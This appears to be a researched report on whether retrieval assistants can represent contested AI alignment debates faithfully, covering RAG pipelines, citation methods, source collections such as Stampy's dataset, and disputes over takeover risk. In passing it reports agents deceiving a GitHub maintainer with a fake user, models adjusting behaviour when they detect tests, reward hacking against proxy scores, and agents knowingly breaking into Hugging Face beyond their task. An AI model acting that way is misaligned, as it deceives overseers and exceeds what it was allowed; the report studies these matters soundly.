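# Can retrieval assistants represent contested AI alignment debates faithfully?

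## How a retrieval assistant builds an answer, and what a faithful one requires

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. A retrieval assistant is a language model that searches a collection of documents, or the web, and writes an answer from what it finds, with citations. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, names You.com's You Chat and the now discontinued Neeva AI as the first public systems of this kind. Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Perplexity and Baidu's Ernie followed. Retrieval assistants compare sources for their users and give them a few paragraphs of prose, whereas search engines gave them ten links to compare themselves.

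AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. Informed people disagree about its central questions, such as how likely advanced systems are to act against human interests and whether today's training methods will still work on them. They argue in papers, essays, forum posts and interviews, and some change their minds over time. Anyone who asks a retrieval assistant one of these questions is therefore asking it to describe a dispute rather than look up a fact.

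### From question to cited answer

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides the usual process into four stages: splitting the documents, turning the pieces into numbers, ranking them, and writing the answer. Attaching citations is a separate task, which some systems do while writing and others do afterwards.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, because a whole book is too coarse a unit to search and often too long to give to a model. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for programmers, gives a default passage length of 800 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 600 English words), with each passage overlapping the next by 400 tokens. A passage ends where it reaches the token limit, so if an essay sets out an opponent's view for three pages before rebutting it, some of its passages will contain only the opponent's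 view.

Next, a second model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get coordinates that are close together. OpenAI's *File search* describes a ready-made search tool that uses 256 numbers per passage by default. The question gets a vector too, and the software compares it with the passage vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

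OpenAI illustrates the advantage of comparing vectors over matching keywords with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0 percent on keyword overlap and 65 percent on similarity of meaning. A sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 40 percent on keywords and 28 percent on meaning. Vector search therefore ranks the useful sentence above the irrelevant one, while keyword search would reverse the order.

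The vectors capture a text's topic better than which side it is on. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, point out that two documents with opposing views on one topic may share a vocabulary, which puts their vectors close together. For example, "This training method will fail" and "this training method will not fail" differ by only one word. The assistant can tell from a high score that a passage is on the subject, but not whether the passages it has retrieved cover both sides.

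Most systems add other steps around this comparison. In Google's search tool for developers, the model first decides whether a search would improve the answer, then writes one or more queries, according to Google's guide. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the question, breaks a complicated one into several searches, matches keywords as well as meanings, and re-ranks the results before any writing starts. In one of OpenAI's examples, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". That change is harmless, but the same kind of rewriting could remove words such as "do most researchers think" from a question about a dispute, even though those words are what make it a question about agreement.

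The search then returns a limited number of passages. OpenAI's returns at most ten by default. A programmer can raise that limit to fifty or set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a minimum score may exclude some useful results. The software adds the returned passages and the question to the model's context, which is the text the model processes as it writes. If none of the passages contains a particular view, the model can still include it from its training, but without a source.

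*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of attaching citations. In the first, the model writes text and citation markers together, choosing each source based on the retrieved passages and what it has written so far. In the second, the model finishes a draft, and a separate pass adds or checks the citations. With the second method, the model can write a sentence before it has a source for it, and the later pass may then cite a passage that merely resembles the sentence.

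In Google's system, a citation links a stretch of the answer, from one character position to another, to a web address. In a short answer about the 2024 European football championship, for example, the first sentence links to Al Jazeera and the second to UEFA. The feature described in Anthropic's *Citations* is more precise. The software splits the documents into sentences, and a claim in the answer can carry the exact sentences that are supposed to support it. A programmer can also supply a title and a note on the context of each document, and the model receives both but cannot cite from them. If the author's name and the date appear only there, the quoted evidence will include neither, which matters for disputes.

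Small specialist assistants follow the same plan, among them the chatbot on AI safety that AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes.

### Deep research agents

In the original design, the assistant searches once and then writes. Hagen and colleagues contrast this fixed pipeline with newer systems in which the model can start another search while writing, for instance to reduce its uncertainty. Deep research agents extend this approach the furthest, searching in many steps and returning a long report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans sub-questions, finds and reads sources, and updates its picture of the subject, repeating these steps until it has enough to write the report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer products for this kind of work.

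*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent has to fetch a page to read it. It adds what it fetches to a pool of evidence and writes the report from that pool. The paper also lists ways this can go wrong. One that bears directly on disputes is that the agent finds conflicting sources, does not work through the conflict, and relies on whichever source it found early or most prominently placed. Another is that the report's outline calls for material the pool does not contain, and the model supplies it from memory.

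Some assistants also divide the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans the work, several others that search in parallel, and a separate agent that handles citations. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, Anthropic writes, "The essence of search is compression". Each searching agent explores one aspect of the question and condenses its findings for the lead agent. If it drops a hedge or a dissenting footnote at this stage, the lead agent may never see it. Repeated searching therefore gives the assistant more chances to find opposing arguments, but also adds steps at which they can be left out.

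### Four requirements

Hagen and colleagues describe an "explainability paradox" in which citations give an impression of transparency even where the link between source and text is weak. Strong links would be nearly enough for a question about a football result, but a faithful answer to a disputed question must meet three other requirements as well.

- **Support.** The sentences follow from the sources. A source supports a sentence if a careful reader of the source would accept the sentence as following from it. A factual sentence that none of the answer's listed sources supports is an unsupported claim.
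- **Attribution.** The answer gives each claim or view to whoever holds it, and makes clear as of when.
- **Coverage.** The serious positions appear. A position is a distinct answer to the disputed question that some informed people hold. Given a reference list of positions, coverage is the share of them that the answer states.
- **Weight.** The answer reports the extent of agreement correctly, so that a reader comes away with a fair idea of how widely informed people hold each position.

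An invented case shows how far apart these can come. Suppose that somebody asks whether training on human ratings, in which people score a model's answers and the training pushes the model toward the high-scoring ones, will keep much more capable systems under control. The assistant replies:

> Training on human ratings will not keep highly capable systems under control. Raters cannot judge work they do not understand, so the training will reward answers that merely look right. Researchers expect the method to fail.

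The first three sentences cite a 2021 essay by a researcher, call her Lindqvist, who makes each of these claims in almost the same words. The fourth cites an interview in which a colleague, Moreau, remarks that researchers expect the method to fail. Anyone who checks the four sentences against the two sources will find that they are all supported, which means only that each sentence follows from its source, not that the source is right.

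The assistant presents Lindqvist's forecast as a finding, without attributing it to her or giving its date. If she had retracted the first claim in a 2025 post, the reader would have no reason to suspect it, because the answer never said the claim was hers.

The answer also fails on coverage. Suppose the same collection holds a paper arguing that the method will keep working because other AI systems can help the raters check difficult work, and a talk arguing that nobody can know whether it will until there are more capable systems to test. The answer gives reasons for only one of these views.

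As for weight, suppose the collection also includes a survey of a hundred researchers. Forty agree with Lindqvist's 2021 view, thirty-five think the method will hold up with help, and twenty-five think it is too early to tell. Moreau was speaking loosely about the people she knows, so although the assistant repeated her remark accurately, the reader now wrongly believes that researchers agree.

Checking sentences one at a time cannot catch most of these faults. Comparing a sentence with its source can show whether it is supported, but judging coverage and weight requires comparing the whole answer with the whole dispute, and a missing position leaves no sentence to check. Fixing one fault also does not fix the others. Writing "Lindqvist argued in 2021" before the first sentence would improve the attribution but still leave out the other two positions. Adding those positions would complete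 the coverage, but readers still could not tell from three paragraphs of equal length how many people hold each view. An assistant could also write a fair, well-attributed and well-proportioned account from memory, then cite sources that contain none of it, and that answer would fail only on support.

Weight is probably the hardest of the four to get right, because measuring agreement among researchers requires asking them, and often nobody has. To answer faithfully in those cases, the assistant has to say that the extent of agreement is unknown, rather than hide this with a phrase like "many experts believe".

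### False consensus and false balance

An answer can get the weight wrong in two opposite directions. One is false consensus, which means presenting a disputed matter as agreed, or agreement as wider than it is. The invented answer does this in its last sentence. The term here describes a text, whereas the "false consensus effect" in psychology is people's tendency to overestimate how many others are like them. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarizes the 1977 study of that effect, in which students made a choice and then estimated how many of their peers would choose the same.

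False balance means presenting a settled matter as disputed, or a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Writers usually do this while trying to be fair. The term comes from criticism of journalism, and the familiar examples are news reports that gave the tobacco or fossil fuel industry's doubts as much space as the scientific evidence.

Agrawal and colleagues put both errors on one scale by measuring the distance between the distribution of opinion in a population and the distribution a reader would infer from the answer. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of opinion that must be moved, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. When every position is equally far from every other, this is just the share of people who would have to change position. In the invented survey, researchers split 40, 35 and 25 percent. A reader of the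 four-sentence answer infers something like 100, 0 and 0, so the distance is 60 percent. If the assistant gave the three positions equal space and the reader inferred an even split, the distance would be about 8 percent. But on a question where researchers split 96, 3 and 1, the same equal layout would give a distance of about 63 percent, which is slightly worse than the one-sided answer to the first question.

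The scheme only partly carries over to alignment. Agrawal and colleagues built it for opinions and tried it on seller forums and hotel reviews, where there is no single right answer. They contrast this with factual questions, on which more documents should narrow the possibilities to one. Most alignment disputes fall between the two. The question of whether a training method will fail on more capable systems has an answer, but nobody knows it yet. Counting the people who hold a view therefore measures how widely it is held but not how good their evidence is, since forty researchers may all rely on the same untested assumption.

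The phrase "most experts" also has no definite meaning unless the assistant specifies the group, because alignment researchers, machine learning researchers in general and staff at the companies that build AI systems may well split differently on the same question.

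## What alignment researchers disagree about

Alignment researchers have four unsettled public disputes that users are likely to ask a retrieval assistant about: how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether current training methods will work on more capable systems, how much looking inside a model can improve safety, and whether loss of control is the right thing to worry about. Each dispute has a crux, a claim that would change a researcher's conclusion if they changed their mind about it.

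### How likely is a catastrophe?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel (2026) published the following week, he described the danger as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year".

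Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further. In *The Problem*, they write that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything), "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal.

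The lowest estimates of extinction risk from AI come from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and domain experts from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3 percent. Few participants changed their minds after months of exchanging arguments, even though they could earn money for persuading others.

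In the best-known survey, conducted in October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely they thought AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to that wording to compare them with language models' own estimates. The median was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Reporting only the median leaves out how little the respondents agreed, which is the survey's most informative result.

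These figures look comparable, but they answer different questions.

| Who | When | Event | Period and condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | June to October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Domain experts (Karger and colleagues) | June to October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues, in Kauk) | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
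| Christiano (in Patel) | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano (in Wells) | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" in a takeover, and that the loss of human self-determination would be terrible even if nobody did. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, however, Christiano says AI will probably kill most of us. The closest remark in the quoted passages is that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well under half.

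Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. They disagreed mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass every human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance of one before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at around 20 percent. They also disagreed about whether the mostly pleasant behavior of current AI systems is good evidence of how vastly more powerful ones would treat people. Someone who expects a slow transition and counts today's good behavior as evidence has two reasons to estimate the risk as low. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that civilization needs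 a plan in either case.

### Will present training methods hold?

At the lectures, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the series is named after, argued that training on human ratings teaches a model to get a high score rather than to help. Hinton said that getting a model to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports the phrase "temporary band-aid, not a cure", but attributes it to "the researchers" jointly, so an assistant could not safely attribute it to either man alone.

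The argument rests on the difference between a goal and the proxy used to measure it. Raters want good work, but the training process can only use their scores. At first, raising the scores also improves the work. With enough optimization, though, the model starts to find answers that score well for other reasons, such as hiding a mistake that the rater would have marked down. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization against a proxy first improved performance on the real standard and then reduced it.

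Christiano gave an example from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake second user to vouch for the code. Christiano also told his audience that systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. The GitHub episode shows that a current agent can deceive people in pursuit of a task, but it can't show how often later systems will do so or whether better training would prevent it.

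Two researchers took opposite sides in an August 2026 debate on whether anyone can fix this for much more capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that "superalignment", the alignment of AI much smarter than people, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, signaled strong disagreement by holding up his hand. A text search can find his answer only because the transcriber added the gesture in brackets. Irving works on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having AI systems argue against each other and point out each other's mistakes. His side hopes that the graders can improve along with the models.

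Other researchers hold positions that fit neither side. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains "very worried" about future ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sketches an approach that starts by getting a model to follow instructions in situations where going rogue could not succeed. The difficulty is then to make that behavior carry over to situations where it could. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out the rest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that this plan is circular, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be too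 dangerous to trust with it.

The main disagreement is over whether a model that learns to behave well where people can check its work will still behave well where they can't. Experiments can approximate this by giving weak graders a task whose answer the experimenters know. These experiments can't reproduce a system that is more capable than everyone involved, so both sides can accept the same results and still disagree.

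The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a detailed reply to Christiano, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He is sympathetic, and observes that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky dates from three months before the lectures, but an assistant looking for "the other side" might well present it as a rebuttal of Christiano, which it isn't.

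### How far can interpretability serve as a safeguard?

If a model can behave well just to pass its tests, one response is to look inside it. Interpretability research studies the numbers a model computes as it works, called activations, to find out how it produces its output. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei also expected it to have benefits beyond safety, such as scientific insight from models that predict protein structures in ways people cannot yet follow.

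In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand neural networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's monitors already rely on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

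Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discussed a case study of models that behave differently when they seem to recognize a test. He said the methods that aimed at near-complete understanding had been useless, while a very simple one worked. That method subtracted the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts.

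These announcements could easily be reduced to "the leading labs have given up on interpretability" or "interpretability now catches misbehavior". Anthropic comes closer to the second on its research page, where it says its techniques make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning "easier to detect". That claim is compatible with Lindsey's, since a tool can make detection easier and still miss too much to be reliable.

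Großmann doubts that any check could guarantee alignment. He cites proofs that no procedure can always determine whether a sufficiently general system meets an alignment standard on every possible input. He rightly adds that these are worst-case results, so particular systems may still be checkable. The proofs are a reason to doubt that certainty is possible, but most interpretability researchers are hoping for less than certainty.

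The main disagreement is whether a partial view of a model will catch the failures that matter most. If dangerous plans tend to leave traces that crude tools can detect, such tools may reduce the risk a lot. If a capable model can hide its plans from its monitors, perhaps only near-complete understanding would be enough, and two leading teams have moved away from pursuing that directly. A commenter on the DeepMind post was modestly hopeful, doubting that anything will "solve" alignment but expecting "major risk reductions" from incremental work. The commenter thought bigger shifts in approach might achieve more or might waste a great deal of time.

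### Is loss of control the right frame?

The researchers in all three disputes so far assume that the main danger is an AI system escaping human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected that assumption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People would therefore have time to decide what to hand over to AI. They recommend building resilience to accidents and misuse rather than designing policies around a future superintelligence.

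The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied that same year that AI is a profoundly abnormal technology. One of its central objections is that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. The main disagreement is whether slow institutions have to adopt powerful AI before it can do great harm, or the decisive steps could happen inside a few laboratories.

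The evidence on adoption partly supports both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. But adoption was probably still below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure any use, including asking a chatbot for a recipe, so they don't show how far people have put AI in charge of critical systems such as power grids.

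In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents can do far more than they can do reliably, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover "for now". He expects people to close the gap by rebuilding their work around what AI needs, and writes that "it is this re-building, not a rebellion, that I'm most worried about". An assistant that sorts people into optimists and pessimists would misrepresent him, because he considers takeover unlikely at present but still worries about AI.

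Großmann objects that alignment is usually described for one system at a time, whereas serious harm may come from many systems, people and institutions acting on one another. Each system could do what its owner intends and still contribute to a result nobody wanted. His own example can support either this view or a concern about loss of control. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face although they recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Someone worried about loss of control will notice that the agents knowingly overstepped, while someone who shares Großmann's view will notice that the agent mentioned what its peers were doing.

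### Facts, forecasts, concepts and values

Researchers who disagree about AI risk may disagree about facts, forecasts, concepts or values, and often about several at once. One example is Christiano's call for AI companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

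Part of his case is a factual claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Evidence can settle whether that is true, so a reader needs to know what the evidence is and whether the companies dispute the claim.

Another part is a forecast that nobody can check yet. Christiano thinks that if the industry does not slow down, there is about a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year. A faithful account of this forecast has to include the event, the deadline, the condition and the date he made it, because leaving out the condition changes his estimate and makes it more alarming.

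The argument also depends on how its terms are defined. "Takeover" has the specific meaning he gave it in Toronto, and "alignment" is more ambiguous. Großmann distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a system is misaligned if it departs from a target fixed in advance, from a broad one, in which harmful results can themselves count as misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its makers wished, and severe harm followed decades later. The system would be aligned in the narrow sense but might be misaligned in the broad one. The two sides could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the system was aligned, so the reader needs both definitions.

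Finally, some disagreements are over values. Two people could accept all of Christiano's facts and numbers and still differ over the pause because they give different weight to delayed cures, national advantage, or a small chance of losing everything. The number of AI researchers on each side is weak evidence of who is right, since skill in building AI gives nobody special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The dispute over whose values an AI system should follow is also of this kind. Großmann describes Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to use principles produced by a fair process, and objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

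### Why there is no neutral reference

Ideally, we would judge whether an assistant has described a dispute fairly by comparing its answer with the distribution of informed opinion. Nobody knows that distribution for these four disputes, and it isn't clear that one exists.

The first obstacle is deciding who counts as informed. Publishing at an AI conference suggests technical skill, but many who do so have never worked on catastrophic risk. Alignment researchers have thought about it far more, but people who already found the risk alarming are also more likely to have chosen that career. Superforecasters have the best record of prediction, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The choice of group largely determines the answer, since the median estimate from the tournament's domain experts was about eight times that of its superforecasters.

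Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues managed to contact took part in the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The general question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5 percent. Another set of respondents was asked about the same outcome specifically through human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the general one, so the respondents were evidently not reporting settled beliefs.

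Views also change faster than surveys appear, and the answers from October 2023 are now three years old. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and become safe. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton's stated estimates have varied. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting 10 percent over 20 years as a figure he would give governments, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent. In September 2026, according to Semafor, he called 10 percent "not unreasonable". An assistant could cite any of these statements accurately, and the reader's impression of what Hinton thinks would depend on which one it cited.

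The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing to an official reference. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its contributors include people on opposite sides of the disputes above. The 2026 edition lists Hinton and Narayanan as senior advisers and Kapoor in the writing group. Its disclaimer says that the text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments behind it. The writers incorporate reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so the published text may not reflect every objection.

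Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement mainly by describing a range of outcomes. They call it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and they give a possible cause for slowing and for accelerating. The summary gives no probabilities for the three paths and does not say who expects which. The first edition, in January 2025, was more direct about disagreement over loss of control. It stated, without names or numbers, that expert opinion varied greatly: some considered loss of control implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

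This careful drafting lets people who disagree put their names to one document, but it also makes the document easy to misuse. An assistant that takes a sentence from it and adds "according to more than 100 experts" attributes the claim to each of them, despite the disclaimer expressly not doing so.

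## Which views the document collection and the search leave out

A retrieval assistant can cite a position only if its collection contains a document that argues for it and the search ranks a passage from that document among the few that reach the model. If either condition fails, the model can still write a careful, well-cited answer that doesn't mention the position. The first condition is easiest to examine in a small specialist assistant whose maintainers publish a list of what it searches.

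### A collection built for alignment

The volunteer-run site AISafety.info hosts a chatbot called Stampy. According to the site, Stampy gives a human-written answer if the site already has one for the visitor's question. Otherwise it generates an answer from a curated dataset. The volunteers therefore influence what visitors read by writing some of the answers and choosing the documents used to generate the rest.

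Those documents make up the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of 14,271 texts in English. Some are selected papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. Others come from three discussion forums: the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The collection also includes Arbital, an explanatory site that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped create, as well as course readings, videos and about twenty blogs and organizations' websites. Judging by file sizes, roughly a third of the text comes from the three forums and a quarter from arXiv.

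The volunteers take a forum post only if it seems relevant and has a minimum karma, the score it gets from readers' votes. The developers' instructions in StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* also describe a script that finds posts without the required topic tags and marks them for removal from the search index. These filters keep out a lot of irrelevant or careless writing, but the minimum karma also excludes good posts that the forum's regular readers disliked.

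Such a selection favors people who write on these forums, and most of them already take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. The maintainers warn people training models on the dataset that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk", and the warning applies equally to searching it. The websites they copy whole include those of Yudkowsky and MIRI, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several researchers with more moderate views. The collection should therefore be fairly good on whether present training methods will keep working, which these people debate among themselves. It is probably weaker on whether loss of control is the right worry at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject that framing, have no site on the list, although a volunteer could have added their essay individually.

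A critical view can reach readers secondhand, as it did in one answer from a 2023 prototype of the chatbot. A user asked why people think AI is an existential risk. The prototype explained the danger and added that some people consider the problem too vague or unlikely to outweigh other problems. It cited the same document for both points, so the reader got the skeptics' view from the source of the argument against them.

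The dataset began with research for a 2022 paper by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, who collected alignment writing to find out who was producing it and how. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel, each with its own prominent researchers, recurring topics and ways of communicating. Their description predates ChatGPT and is now out of date, but it still suggests why the choice of sources matters, since a collection that leaves out one place of publication may lose most of a subfield. They also trained a classifier on alignment articles and found that it could detect relevant ones they had missed. This saves work, but the classifier will find articles like those it was trained on, and might miss a criticism written in the vocabulary of law or economics.

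Newer collections have similar gaps. In the comments on *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a reader pointed to two sites where interpretability researchers publish. The compiler had nothing from one, Distill, and had missed two papers from the other. Both sites are in Stampy's dataset. Anyone who collects papers mainly from arXiv can easily miss work published elsewhere.

Stampy's future is uncertain. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, the AISafety.info team wrote that "Stampy is about to die" and that a skeleton crew was spending $6,000 a month, half the usual amount. The appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal. The site was still publishing in February 2026, when *Your personalised AI Safety research feed* listed a new article from it. The team also promised to finish "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with". MIRI's staff would be good at spotting mistakes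 in how the chatbot presents their own arguments, but they hold one of the most pessimistic positions in the debate, so their approval would be weak evidence that it treats their critics fairly.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Stampy's balance or citation accuracy. *Chatbot with Your Data* (July 2023), by a developer, lists "more thorough benchmarked testing" as remaining work. The closest thing to an evaluation is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, informal notes by someone who watched screen recordings of visitors from June to August 2024. Developers accounted for much of the early use. The note-taker thought Stampy's replies to sincere questions from outsiders "all seem satisfactory", but did not check whether they omitted a position or cited the right sources.

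The notes record some faults that affect what visitors read. A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message. Another visitor asked "What is instrumental convergence?" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources) and got a generated answer, even though the site had a human-written one. Others used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese and were apparently satisfied, although its document collection is in English.

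### What web search brings in

General assistants search the open web, where the critics missing from a specialist collection are easier to find, but what their users see depends on which sites the search engine and the assistant select. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined this selection using 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, twenty each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They put each claim to four assistants in several wordings. They then checked the cited sources against the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 websites, and against lists of fact-checkers and categories such as government sites and research publications.

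| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Few sources were outright unreliable, and the remaining rated ones fell in between. The last column looks worse partly because an assistant that cites twenty sources has more chances to include a bad one. The assistants did worst on subjects where people actively spread falsehoods. On the war in Ukraine, they cited around 130 disinformation sources in total, about three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 85.8 percent of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8 percent when it did not. These assistants are from 2025, so the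 ranking may no longer hold.

For alignment, the harder problem is that a credible source can still give only one side. Vykopal and colleagues excluded unrated sites from their percentages, and many of the forums and personal blogs where alignment researchers argue are probably unrated. An assistant that preferred well-rated outlets would tend to cite a newspaper's account of Paul Christiano's lectures over a blogger's point-by-point reply to him. It would avoid some nonsense but leave out much of the debate. Perplexity had the most credible sources but drew on only 754 different sites, compared with GPT-5's 2,425. Vykopal and colleagues also cite Yang's earlier analysis of more than 65,000 responses, in which news citations were heavily concentrated among a few outlets.

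### How a short list misses a position

Even if a collection contains every position, the assistant reads only a few passages from it and can miss some of them. Suppose that one passage in five on some question argues for the minority view, and that the search picks passages independently and at random. Each pick then has a 0.8 probability of missing the minority view. An assistant that reads five passages would miss the view entirely with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and one that reads ten would miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

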